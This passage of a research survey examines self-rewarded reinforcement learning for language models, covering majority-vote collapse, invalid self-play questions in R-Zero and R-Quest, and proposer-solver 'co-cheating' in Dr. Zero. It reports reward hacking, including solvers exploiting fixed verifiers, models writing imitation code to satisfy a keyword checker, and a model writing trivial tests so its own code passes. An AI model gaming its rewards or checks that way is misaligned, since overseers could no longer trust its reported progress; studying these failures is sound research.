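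The researchers then trained the smallest Qwen model on 448 sets of 2 to 64 questions, updating the same parameters for every question in a set. In sets of 64, the answer that led at the start won on 68% of questions, close to the predicted 67% and well below the 83% expected if questions did not share parameters. Training on other questions overturned many early leads. In Wilson and colleagues' results on mathematics, the same effect corrected wrong majorities, but nothing in Hwang and colleagues' account makes it favour correct answers. Questions that lock in early keep pushing the other questions towards their own winning letters.

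After lock-in, these reversals stopped. In the sets that the researchers kept training for 300 steps, 1,792 questions reached the 95% threshold, and no other answer overtook the winner on any of them. The experiment used single-letter answers and plain updates, with no KL penalty, clipping or exploration bonus. Hwang and colleagues leave open how well their law would describe a model that writes long solutions and can reach an answer by many routes.

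### One answer for every question

In several long training runs, models have ended up giving the same answer to almost every question. If wrong answers became permanent separately for each question, a model would instead give different wrong answers to different questions.

Shafayat and colleagues documented this in 2025, in the same run on the DAPO problems that had initially raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores. Accuracy on separate competition problems peaked after about 400 to 600 steps. The reward then jumped, accuracy collapsed, and the model's outputs moved sharply away from the original model's. The researchers found strings of almost random tokens followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. They saw a similar decline on an easier set of 12,000 problems after more than two passes through it. They attribute the collapse to the reward, which measures only consistency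 and is therefore highest when the model always gives the same answer.

A wrong answer can become permanent even when the model's reasoning still leads towards the right one. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, using the model's own majority answers as labels. The model improved at first and collapsed after about 500 steps. They print two responses from step 846, one to a problem about a sucrose solution and one about a moment of inertia. Both work towards the correct result, 68.4 grams for the first and a formula for the second, but then give 0 as the final answer. Each earned the full reward because all the other responses also gave 0. Two responses can't show how often this happened, but Rahman and colleagues report that the model answered 0 regardless of the problem.

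Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, tracked a similar collapse step by step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 mathematics problems with eight responses per vote. The average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, apparently out of a maximum of 2 that includes a point for correct formatting, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the last 50 steps, the model was answering 1 almost every time, which explains the remaining accuracy, since 1 was the true answer to about 2.4% of the problems.

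Ye and colleagues prove that a model that has collapsed to giving the same answer to every question tends to stay collapsed. Each answer's logit has a component shared across all questions. When an answer wins a vote on one question, this component rises and makes the same answer slightly more likely on every other question, where it can then win more votes. Once the model gives that answer everywhere, all rewards are equal and the votes produce no further update. If a different answer occasionally appears, it loses the vote and training suppresses it. The proof does not show that ordinary training must lead to collapse, and it leaves out the KL penalty, which would still pull the model back towards its earlier version.

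The penalty may help explain why the reasoning can survive. It adds up over tokens, so changing a short final answer incurs a much smaller penalty than changing hundreds of tokens of working. In Ye and colleagues' run, the answer tokens drifted quickly from the original model while the reasoning tokens drifted slowly, and the overall divergence stayed low. A developer who tracked only overall divergence would have caught the collapse Shafayat and colleagues reported but missed this one.

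A model can also become unanimous on each question separately. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, almost none of which it could solve. The voted labels were almost all wrong throughout training, but the share of responses that agreed with the vote still climbed towards 100%, and accuracy ended at zero. They did not report that the model gave the same answer to different questions.

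### How good first updates can end in collapse

These collapses don't necessarily contradict Wilson and colleagues' finding that updates based on votes point in almost the same direction as updates based on true labels. They measured individual updates within the first few dozen steps, when mistakes on different questions had little in common. If the model starts to answer 1 everywhere, the wrong labels all reward the same mistake. If 30% of the labels were wrong, true gradients kept their measured alignment of 0.022, and the errors had an alignment of 0.5, then by the formula for combining errors across a batch, the cosine between the two updates could not exceed 0.57, however large the batch.

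Errors also build up through repetition. A single question has little influence on any one update, but its wrong label pushes the model in much the same direction every time the question returns. Suppose that in one pass this push has a size of 1 and the random errors from other questions have a combined size of 10. The push grows in proportion to the number of passes, while the random errors grow only with its square root, so the two are equal after 100 passes. Wang and colleagues' AIME run was set to make 240 passes through its 30 problems.

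Another experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that repeatedly taking labels from the model's current answers does more damage than wrong labels alone. They started from true labels and replaced up to 70% of them with the model's own most common wrong answer, chosen once before training. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science. With voted labels, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed on science after a sudden jump in reward. The fixed labels had an advantage because at least 30% of them were true, but they also stayed the same as the model's answers changed. If the model began answering 0 to everything, its answers would match every new vote but hardly any of the fixed labels.

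A better starting model can delay the problem. In Rahman and colleagues' comparison, only the models specialized in mathematics improved with voting and did not later collapse. Llama-3.2-3B also improved with voted labels after they trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions. They kept only solutions with correct final answers, so this preparation depended on outside labels. Ye and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-14B-Base for ten passes and saw no sudden collapse, but its accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%.

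Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training when performance peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. This preserves the gain but limits how long the model can learn from its own votes, so other researchers have tried changing the votes or what the model learns from them.

### Ignoring or discounting weak majorities

The simplest change is to skip any question without a clear majority. In the example where the wrong answer leads by 0.45 to 0.40, the model would not train on the question while the two answers were this close, and learning from other questions might help the right answer become the more common one. Hwang and colleagues suggest that developers could use their predictions to identify such questions in advance and use a limited supply of true labels on them.

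Wang and colleagues keep these questions but train on them more cautiously. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, pairs responses that match the label with responses that don't, and trains the model to prefer the matching ones. When the majority is weak, the method gives more weight to pairs in which the model already prefers the matching response. The model has less to learn from those pairs, so the update tends to be smaller. Compared with using fixed weights in the same method, adjusting them to the strength of each majority raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy from 42.0% to 45.8% on AMC competition problems and from 72.3% to 73.3% on MATH-500.

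The full PC-Dr.DPO method did at least as well as the best of three rivals in 24 of 30 model-benchmark combinations. The largest differences came where ordinary voting failed badly. On the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, TTRL lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. But on AIME 2025, both methods collapsed with the same two models.

Discounting weak majorities reduces errors caused by too few samples, but not errors the model makes consistently. The size of a majority comes from the same responses as the label, so it isn't independent evidence that the label is correct. A wrong answer with 90% of the votes therefore gets more weight in training than a right answer with 45%.

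### Asking in other words, or asking an earlier version

A label carries more information if it comes from a different set of responses than the ones it grades. In *Co-Reward* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the model answers both the original question and a paraphrase of it, and the majority answer to each version becomes the label for responses to the other. An answer that depends on a quirk of the wording is then less likely to be rewarded, but a mistake in method, such as dropping decimals after a division, would appear in responses to both versions and still be rewarded.

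Two teams with competing methods tested Co-Reward and got mixed results. Ye and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint on nine benchmarks. Co-Reward averaged 34.7% on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, against 32.6% for ordinary voting, but did slightly worse than voting on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. It also became unstable in longer training, although its outputs grew more random instead of converging on one answer. Wang and colleagues used the final checkpoint, so any late collapse counted against a method. Co-Reward beat TTRL in only 2 of their 30 combinations, and each method collapsed in three.

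An earlier version of the model can also help choose the label. Besides adjusting for weak majorities, Wang and colleagues compare the current model with the version before its last update. For each answer, they add up how much more likely the update made the responses that lead to it, then use the answer with the highest total as the label. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this method scored 45.8% on AMC and 73.3% on MATH-500, compared with 44.6% and 71.4% when they counted votes instead.

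The system also keeps a cache of older answers. The first time all 32 responses to a question agree, it stores them. If a later vote chooses a different answer, the model trains on the stored responses instead of the new label. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 58.4% on MATH-500 with the cache and 56.3% without it. The cache preserves correct answers that later updates might have erased, but it also preserves a wrong answer if all 32 responses agreed on it first. Successive versions of one model share nearly all of their parameters, so a mistake learned before this training began is likely to be present in each of them.

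### Keeping the answer tokens out of the update

Ye and colleagues' method, OM-GRPO, still uses the model's own answers to set the rewards, but it doesn't train the model on the tokens of the final answer. When a response gives a popular answer, training makes its reasoning more likely without directly making the answer more likely. The model therefore has to reach the popular answer through its reasoning, which differs from question to question, and can't earn a higher reward simply by learning to write 1 after any solution.

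The reward is also graded, unlike a majority vote. It equals the share of all answers that match the response's own, so the second most popular answer still gets some credit. To estimate these shares better, the model compares pairs of its own solutions and gives a short answer after each comparison, which also counts towards the shares.

The masking seems to prevent collapse. When Ye and colleagues kept the new reward but trained on the answer tokens as usual, the collapse returned. When they gave the answer tokens a quarter of the normal update, training stayed stable. At half, it slowly got worse, and at three quarters, it collapsed quickly. On Qwen3-14B-Base, the full method peaked at 80.6% and finished at 80.3%, while ordinary voting ended below its starting point.

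On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, OM-GRPO averaged 35.2% over the nine benchmarks, close to the 35.6% reached with true labels. When the models trained directly on the questions of five mathematics benchmarks, OM-GRPO scored 46.9% and voting scored 42.7% on a combined average of single-response accuracy and success within several attempts. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, voting lowered this average from 36.9% to 35.1%, while OM-GRPO raised it to 39.1%.

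With masking, the model can also recover on hard questions. Ye and colleagues followed 3,795 problems on which none of the first eight responses was correct. During training with OM-GRPO, the model produced at least one correct response to about 65% of them. A single correct response at any point was enough to count, so some of these successes were probably lucky guesses that did not last.

OM-GRPO blocks the shortcut of attaching one popular answer to every question, but it doesn't make the labels more independent. If most responses use the same faulty method and reach the same wrong number, OM-GRPO still rewards that method.

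### Training a verifier alongside

Any tally of final answers would count the two responses that reasoned correctly and then answered 0 as votes for 0, but a reader could see that their conclusions didn't follow. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) is designed to use this kind of evidence. A single model alternates between solving problems and checking solutions. Majority votes provide training labels for the checking role, and the checks then help filter out popular answers that are wrong. During training, the accuracy of the checks rose from about 55% to over 85%.

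If correct and incorrect solutions were equally common, a verifier with 55% accuracy would be barely better than guessing, so it would have contributed little at first. Training the verifier alongside the solver lets it adapt as the solver's mistakes change. A fixed verifier can't, and Ye and colleagues found that solvers quickly learned to exploit fixed verifiers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base in three runs, each rewarded with scores from a different model built to judge steps of reasoning. In all three, accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within about 40 training steps.

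A verifier that reads the reasoning in each response can reject an answer even when every response agrees on it, because it uses evidence that a majority vote leaves out. But in CoVerRL, the verifier learned what counts as correct from the same votes and shares its parameters with the solver. If the model has learned a false formula, it can use the formula to solve a problem and then approve it when checking the solution.

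## What goes wrong when the model also chooses the questions?

In most of the experiments with voted labels, people wrote the questions, so nearly every question had a correct answer. A proposer can write questions that have no answer, and the reward in R-Zero and similar loops encourages this.

### What a split vote can mean

R-Zero's proposer gets the highest reward when the solver's most common answer gets half the votes. A hard but sensible question can split the votes that way, but so can an invalid question, which has no determinate answer because it is ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Suppose the proposer asks for the area of a rectangle, given only that its perimeter is 20. Five of the solver's ten responses give 25, the area if the rectangle is a square, three give 24, the area if the sides are 4 and 6, and two give other answers. The label is 25, the proposer gets the full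 reward for a split vote, and the question passes the filter, which keeps questions whose labels have three to seven votes.

This problem also affects valid questions, but less severely. The proposer gets more reward for questions that are hard for the solver, and the majority answer is more often wrong on hard questions. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found on several benchmarks that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty.

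The filter can then produce a training set with a smaller share of valid questions than the proposer's output. Suppose a proposer writes 1,000 questions, of which 800 are valid, and the filter passes 30% of the valid questions and 60% of the invalid ones. The training set contains 240 valid and 120 invalid questions, so 67% of it is valid, compared with 80% of the proposer's output. If the proposer's output later drops to 60% valid, the same pass rates give a training set that is 43% valid.

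Huang and colleagues expect the filter to act as quality control, but it does so only for questions with widely scattered answers. It also removes questions on which eight or more responses agree, and most of those are probably valid. The net effect depends on how many questions of each kind it removes.

A similar problem exists outside self-play. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examines SWE-Gym, a collection of software-repair tasks in which some of the tests reject correct repairs. Dropping tasks the model never solves removes many flawed ones, but these gave almost no reward and so taught the model little. The flawed tasks the model sometimes passes stay in the training set. On one of them, 30 of 40 attempts met the task's requirements but got no reward, while the only rewarded attempt did more than the task required.

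### R-Zero's labels, round by round

Huang and colleagues checked R-Zero's labels twice. They first took 200 questions from each of three rounds and treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. The second check covered four rounds and used answers from Google's Gemini as the reference. They also ran a version of R-Zero in which one model played both roles. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, with each solver's average score on the mathematics benchmarks.

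| Round | Labels correct (GPT-4o) | Labels correct (Gemini) | Score | One model, labels correct (Gemini) | One model, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 71.0% | 48.1 | 63.4% | 47.3 |
| 2 | 69.0% | 56.2% | 48.4 | 46.6% | 47.0 |
| 3 | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.1 | 32.6% | 45.6 |
| 4 | – | 42.2% | 46.5 | 33.8% | 43.9 |

Both checks show a steep decline, but they differ by 8 points in the first round and 14 in the third. Each check treats another model's answers as correct, so a mistake by GPT-4o or Gemini can make a correct label look wrong. An invalid question also has no correct answer, but the reference model still has to answer it. If GPT-4o assumes that the rectangle is a square, as the solver did, the check counts the label 25 as correct.

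The same difficulty affects the evidence that the proposer learned to write harder questions. The first-round solver's answers matched GPT-4o's on 59% of first-round questions but only 47% of third-round ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that the questions became harder, but the match rate would also fall if more questions had no answer.

*Tempo-Zero* (2026), a self-play system for reasoning about video, provides a way to check voted labels without relying on another model. Its questions come from executable worlds, so a program can compute each answer. Majority voting would have mislabeled 52.5% of 7,420 questions, with rates of 56.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 48.2% for the 8-billion one. Video questions differ from competition mathematics, but the result shows that voted labels can be wrong about half the time even when every question has a definite answer.

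The one-model version of R-Zero did worse than the two-model version in every round. Its score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 32.6% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. A simpler reason may also be that training a single model to write questions that split the vote changes how it answers them, whereas in the two-model version the solver stays frozen while the proposer trains. This could explain why the one-model version's labels were already less accurate in the first round.

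### Are wrong labels the cause of the decline?

Larger models improved for more rounds before declining. Huang and colleagues' smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored best after the first round and then declined, while the 4-billion model improved for three rounds before dropping sharply. Yet their labels deteriorated at almost the same rate. In every round, label accuracy, as measured with Gemini, was within 4 points across the 0.6-, 1.7- and 4-billion models.

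The smallest model's labels were 70.6% correct at its best checkpoint, whereas the largest model was still at its best with labels that were 48.8% correct, so the decline does not begin at the same label accuracy in every model. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that label noise is not the only cause of the decline. They suggest that training only on self-made data may also reduce a model's diversity or amplify its biases.

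The gap in label accuracy between the two models shrinks from 22 points to about 5 if each model's labels are matched with the round in which it trained on them. The 0.6-billion-parameter model got worse in the second round, when 53.4% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model improved in the third, when 48.8% were correct. A small model may simply tolerate fewer wrong labels than a large one.

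Other studies suggest that the kind of error matters as well as the number. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) concludes that wrong self-generated labels are the main cause of collapse, but that some do much more harm than others. When true labels were limited, the best strategy was to use them to correct the labels that most distorted the model's GRPO advantages. Training still collapsed when the same number of true labels was used to correct wrong labels chosen in other ways.

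In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how reward errors affect training by corrupting the rewards of two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums with decimals. Moderate random errors slowed learning but hardly affected the final result. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", progress levelled off early. When it accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero because the models learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. In another comparison, one pattern of errors caused a collapse, while a pattern with a higher error rate caused only a plateau.

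Equally accurate sets of labels can have very different effects, so the lack of an accuracy threshold is weak evidence against wrong labels as the cause. The amount of error still matters. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of faulty rewards, describes an experiment that replaced reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Replacing 10% of them lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8.

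### Invalid and repeated questions

In *Questioning the Questions* (2026), Li, Huang and colleagues, including two of R-Zero's authors, reran R-Zero on Qwen3-4B-Base. They used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, to check whether 200 questions from each round were valid. It classified 76.5% as valid in the first round but only 39.5% in the fifth. Among fifth-round questions that passed the agreement filter, the share was 27.64%. These two fifth-round figures imply that an invalid question was about 1.7 times as likely as a valid one to pass the filter, close to the factor of two in the invented example.

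The first-round figure also casts doubt on the earlier check by GPT-4o, which marked 79% of R-Zero's labels as correct. That is slightly more than the share of questions that GPT-5.6-Sol rated as valid, even before filtering. The figures come from different runs, but GPT-4o probably marked some labels as correct on questions that had no answer.

In a larger collection of 1,317 invalid questions, 28.9% contained a contradiction, 27.5% had no solution, 23.9% were ambiguous and 13.7% lacked necessary information.

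Li, Huang and colleagues tested whether invalid questions do harm by training two solvers on sets of 1,273 questions. Both sets contained the same 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set, and in the other GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired them while trying to keep the subject and difficulty the same. The two solvers improved similarly at first and then diverged. The one trained on repaired questions finished with an average of 49.91 on seven mathematics benchmarks. The other finished with 46.54, barely above the untrained model's 46.17. The repairs may have improved the questions in other ways too, since a stronger model wrote them.

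Errors can do much more damage when the model also chooses the questions. In *Survive or Collapse*, a model predicts the output of programs it has written, and a check normally admits only programs that run and give the same output twice. When the reward depended on agreement among the solver's answers, accuracy rose from about 14% before training to 67% with the check, but fell to 0.7% without it. Once the solver settled on arbitrary answers, it earned higher rewards on the corrupted tasks than on the clean ones, because its answers agreed most easily on tasks with no correct output.

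Li, Huang and colleagues also found that R-Zero's proposer kept writing the same few kinds of question. In a sample of 200 questions from the fifth round's training set, three types made up 59.5%. The combined share of the five most common types rose from 17% in the first round to 69% in the fifth.

R-Zero's repetition penalty missed most of this repetition because it compares questions by their wording, and it split the largest question type into 22 clusters. If a type made up 20% of a batch, splitting it into 22 equal clusters would reduce the penalty on each of its questions from 0.2 to less than 0.01.

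### Teaching the solver to reject questions

Li, Huang and colleagues propose R-Quest, which adds a validity check and a novelty check to R-Zero. Before self-play starts, the solver trains for 15 steps on 1,943 questions from earlier R-Zero rounds, of which 1,141 are invalid. It can reject any question by answering INVALID. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or a correct rejection, −0.5 for rejecting a valid question, and 0 for any other wrong answer.

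During self-play, the solver responds nine times to each new question. If more than half of the responses reject the question, the proposer's reward is 1/2 minus the share of rejections, so a unanimous rejection gives a reward of -0.5. Otherwise, the solver answers the question ten more times, and the proposer gets half the reward that R-Zero would give for the same vote split.

But the proposer gets this reward only if the question is also new. A frozen copy of the base model compares the question with eight others chosen at random from the same batch, and the reward drops to zero if any of them is the same type of exercise. A question passes about 43% of the time (0.9⁸) if its type makes up 10% of the batch, and about 6% of the time (0.7⁸) if its type makes up 30%.

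In the ten-round experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base, ordinary R-Zero peaked at 49.10 in the third round and fell to 34.60 by the tenth, well below the untrained model's score. R-Quest scored higher than R-Zero's peak in every round and reached its best score, 51.92, in the last. From the fourth round on, GPT-5.6-Sol judged at least 94.5% of R-Quest's questions valid.

R-Quest's labels also stayed more accurate than R-Zero's. Even among valid questions, which had an answer, only 2.06% of R-Zero's labels were correct in the tenth round, compared with 54.69% of R-Quest's. R-Quest was still improving although nearly half of these labels were wrong, which supports Huang and colleagues' view that the share of wrong labels doesn't by itself determine when a model declines.

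The validity check contributed more than the novelty check. The model collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, but declined more gently and stayed above the base model when only the novelty check was removed. Comparing each question with 16 others instead of eight made the questions more varied, reducing the share of the five most common types from 30.0% to 16.8% in the fourth round. It also lowered the mathematics scores, perhaps because the proposer could no longer write harder versions of a familiar exercise.

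On 297 held-out questions, the tenth-round solver rejected 86% of the invalid ones, but its balanced accuracy of 72.93% implies that it also rejected about 40% of the valid ones. These figures come from one response per question, not a vote among nine. Still, a proposer trained against such a check could learn to avoid valid questions that look invalid.

R-Quest also depends on outside help. GPT-5.6-Sol labelled the initial questions as valid or invalid and supplied reference answers for the valid ones, and people reviewed unresolved cases. The loop doesn't call a stronger model again, but these examples make up 10% of the solver's training data in every round. The initial training alone raised the average only from 46.17 to 47.07. The repeated examples may have contributed more, but ordinary R-Zero uses no such examples, so comparing it with R-Quest can't separate their effect from that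 of the two checks.

### Rewarding new or disputed questions

Other methods change the proposer's reward without checking whether a question is valid. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) noticed that R-Zero penalizes repetition only within a batch, so the proposer can return to old questions in later rounds. They had GPT-4o compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones, and the share labeled as duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over R-Zero's rounds.

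R-Diverse keeps a memory of earlier questions and penalizes the proposer for writing similar ones. To measure similarity, a separate coding model translates each question into a short program that would solve it, and a second model turns the program into a list of numbers for comparison. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and wheels can then count as nearly the same question. Old questions also make up 30% of the solver's training data. With these changes, the share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53%.

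In Li, He and colleagues' own tests, R-Diverse raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 42.58 to 52.59 over five rounds, while with R-Zero, it peaked at 49.1 and then fell to 42.9. Removing R-Diverse's memory-based method lowered the final score by 3.0 points, and going back to comparing wording lowered it by 2.1.

In *OCNR*, Lee, Nam and colleagues (2026) measure novelty from the solver's internal representations instead. They train a small detector on questions the solver has practised, and the proposer gets a higher reward for questions the detector doesn't recognize. A newly worded question can therefore count as old if the solver processes it much like the questions it has practised.

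Li, Huang and colleagues implemented both methods from their published descriptions and compared them with R-Quest on two base models. The table shows each method's best average score across seven mathematics benchmarks within five rounds.

| Method | Qwen3-4B-Base | OctoThinker-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.17 | 24.90 |
| R-Zero | 49.10 | 28.25 |
| OCNR | 49.57 | 28.12 |
| R-Diverse | 49.82 | 28.61 |
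| R-Quest | 51.64 | 30.69 |

R-Diverse beat R-Zero on the Qwen model by 3.5 points in its own paper but by only 0.7 here, and OCNR did slightly worse than R-Zero on OctoThinker. The comparison comes from a competing team, and best scores don't show what happens after the peak, where both methods are supposed to help most. These results still fit the finding that variety alone didn't prevent R-Quest's late collapse, since a new question can still be invalid.

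In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Selvendran and Zhang (2026) reward the proposer when different solvers disagree. The three solvers are a trained Qwen3-4B model at two sampling temperatures (settings that control how random its answers are) and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Each generates ten answers and keeps the most common one. The disagreement reward is the entropy of the three resulting answers, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 0 if all three match, about 0.58 if one differs, and 1 if all differ. The proposer receives half of this reward in addition to the usual reward for split votes.

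The resulting solver beat one trained for a single round of R-Zero by an average of 1.34 points on three competition-level benchmarks, but lost 0.60 points on the easier GSM8K. It also came from an additional round of proposer training, which may account for some of the gain. The researchers did not test whether the method prevents a decline over many rounds. Two of the three solvers share weights, so they are likely to share mistakes.

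Rewarding disagreement between solvers could also strengthen the selection effect. If a question is missing a condition and three solvers each fill it in differently, they will give three different answers, and the proposer gets the maximum disagreement reward. This reward rose from 0.61 to 0.72 during training, which could mean that the questions became harder, that more of them became invalid, or both.

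### Do repeated questions make errors line up?

In Wilson and colleagues' experiments, label errors on varied, human-written problems largely cancelled out. Errors would presumably align when a proposer keeps writing the same few types of question, but none of the self-play studies measured how closely they align in a batch of proposer-written questions.

Wilson and colleagues' formula can illustrate the possible effect. In a hypothetical, very large batch, three question types each make up 20% of the questions, every other question has its own type, and 40% of the labels are wrong. Two randomly chosen questions then have about a 12% chance of being the same type. We assume that errors have an alignment of 0.4 within a type and none across types. True gradients also have an alignment of 0.4 within a type, but keep their measured alignment of 0.022 across types. The table compares the resulting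 cosine between the vote-based and true-label updates with the cosine for varied questions.

| Questions in the batch | Error alignment | True gradient alignment | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied, as measured on human-written problems | 0.0003 | 0.022 | 0.999 |
| Three repeated types, wrong labels spread evenly | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.95 |
| Three repeated types, wrong labels all in two of them | 0.20 | 0.067 | 0.82 |

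Repetition alone does limited damage in this example because it also makes the true gradients more alike. The error in the update is larger when the solver gets whole types of question wrong. The 0.4 is invented, and the real figure could be much lower or higher.

The closest experiment comes from Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. Ding wanted to explain why, in He and colleagues' experiments, training without true labels was stable on 128 problems or fewer but consistently failed on 512 or more. In Ding's mathematical model, each of N questions has two possible answers. Question i has a logit zᵢ, which depends partly on a parameter of its own and partly on one that all questions share. Voting changes it at the rate

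change in zᵢ = (η/N) × F(zᵢ) + η × λ² × (average of F over all questions)

Here η is the step size, λ is the strength of the shared parameter, and F is the average push from a vote. With three samples per vote, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of the first answer. Each question's own push shrinks as N grows, but the shared push does not. If half the questions lean toward each answer, the shared pushes cancel at first. A small imbalance then grows while most questions are undecided (p between about 0.21 and 0.79). With more questions, each takes longer to settle, so the imbalance has more time to grow. Above a critical number of questions, they all end up with the same answer.

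Ding also trained small neural networks with voted labels on a simple task, deciding whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Ordinary networks often collapsed to a single answer, more often with larger training sets. A version designed to cancel any push shared by all questions never collapsed. The collapses returned when Ding put a shared push back in.

In a further experiment, Ding added a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common. The networks stopped giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because they settled on another shared pattern unrelated to the task. This pattern resembles a faulty method, such as always dropping decimals, more than a bias toward one answer.

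These results show that shared errors can build up and ruin training, but not that repeated question types cause those errors. Ding used a fixed set of questions without deliberate repetition, and did not use a pretrained language model. Under the theory, similar questions could strengthen the push towards a common mistake, but they could also strengthen an opposite effect that Ding identifies, in which becoming more certain on one question helps the network keep its different answers to others. Measuring how closely the label errors align in R-Zero's fifth round, where three question types made up most of the sample, would be a more direct test.

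## Can the question-writer and the answerer come to share the same false answer?

The proposer and the solver usually start as copies of one model, so they share many mistakes before self-play begins, and training can add more. Collusion here means that optimization leads both roles to the same wrong answer. This requires no intent or communication, since each role only adapts to its own reward.

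*False Frontiers* (Meijia Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "co-cheating" for a question-writer and answerer coming to share the same false answer. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-collusion" for a single model that writes trivial tests so that its own code will pass. That model gains directly from agreement. In the loop studied in *False Frontiers*, the question-writer usually gets less reward as agreement rises, but the two roles still came to share errors.

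### How Dr. Zero makes its labels

Chen's team audited *Dr. Zero*, a self-play loop from Meta and the University of Illinois that trains models to answer questions with a search engine. The proposer receives a passage from Wikipedia and a required number of hops, or linked facts. For a three-hop question, it should pick something named in the passage, search for a fact about it, search again for a fact about the result, and write a question whose answer is the end of the chain. The solver sees only the question and can search the same articles.

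The proposer's answer becomes the label without a vote, so a single draft determines what counts as correct. The designers prompt the proposer to support every step with a passage, but they acknowledge that this reduces wrong and ambiguous answers without eliminating them.

In the original tests, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct averaged 32.6% on seven question-answering benchmarks after training with the loop. Search-R1, a similar agent trained on human-written questions and answers, scored 32.7%. With the loop, the 7-billion-parameter model peaked at 37.2% after two iterations and fell to 36.0% after the third.

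*Dr. Free* reproduced the loop and found that the proposer mostly skipped the searches. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the proposer wrote 99.995% of its supposedly multi-hop questions without searching, and with Qwen3-4B about 85%. The answer already appeared in the starting passage for 96% and 84% of these questions, respectively. Most question-answer pairs therefore each relied on a single document, and if the proposer misread it, it had no other source to correct the label.

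### Five measures of agreement and truth

Chen and colleagues compare each label with each solver response and check both against the evidence. Label truth is the share of pairs in which the label is correct, and solver truth is the share in which the response is correct. Agreement is the share in which the two match, and false agreement is the share in which they match and are both wrong. Lost credit is the share in which the solver is right but earns nothing because the label is wrong.

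The table shows two invented sets of 100 pairs, one from early in training and one from later.

| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 57 |
| Same wrong answer | 8 | 16 |
| Only the solver right | 10 | 4 |
| Only the label right | 20 | 15 |
| Different wrong answers | 7 | 8 |
| **Label truth** | 75 | 72 |
| **Solver truth** | 65 | 61 |
| **Agreement** | 63 | 73 |
| **False agreement** | 8 | 16 |
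| **Lost credit** | 10 | 4 |

A developer without an answer key sees only agreement, which rises from 63 to 73 while the labels and the responses both get worse. The gap between agreement and solver truth follows a simple rule:

agreement − solver truth = false agreement − lost credit

Early on, the gap is 8 − 10 = −2, so agreement slightly understates how often the solver is right. Later it is 16 − 4 = +12, so agreement overstates it. Wrong labels do some harm in both cases, but they make progress look better than it is only when the solver repeats them more often than it gives the right answer instead.

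### When a wrong label pays

Dr. Zero rewards its proposer based on k, the number of the solver's five responses that match the proposer's label. The reward is (5 − k)/4 when k is 1 to 4, so it falls from 1 for one match to 0.25 for four, and it is zero when k is 0 or 5. The proposer can also get up to 0.5 for correct formatting. If the label is wrong and none of the solver's responses match it, the proposer therefore gets no reward for the label, and the solver learns nothing from it.

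If each response matches the label independently with probability q, the proposer's expected reward is

5/4 × (1 − q) × (1 − (1 − q)⁴)

| Chance that a response matches the label | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 2% | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.59 |
| 33% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 80% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 |

The formula is the same for true and false labels, so a wrong label can get a higher reward than a correct one. Suppose the solver answers a question correctly 80% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 20%. The proposer's expected reward is 0.25 if it writes the correct label and 0.59 if it writes that wrong answer as the label. As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for correct labels on familiar questions, but it can still get a high reward for a wrong label that the solver occasionally gives as its answer.

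Training can make a solver's rare mistake more common. Suppose a biography describes an engineer who was born in Lyon and grew up in Geneva. The proposer misreads it, asks where the engineer was born, and writes Geneva as the label. The solver answers Lyon four times and Geneva once. With GRPO, the Geneva response gets an advantage of +2 and each Lyon response gets −0.5, so the solver becomes more likely to answer Geneva.

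In a later round, the proposer is given the same biography and generates a question about the engineer's country of birth, with Switzerland as the label. Before training on the earlier question, the solver might have answered Switzerland 2% of the time. If it now gives that answer 20% of the time, the proposer's expected reward rises from 0.10 to 0.59. The proposer's update then makes it more likely to generate similar questions, and training on their labels makes the solver more likely to repeat the mistake.

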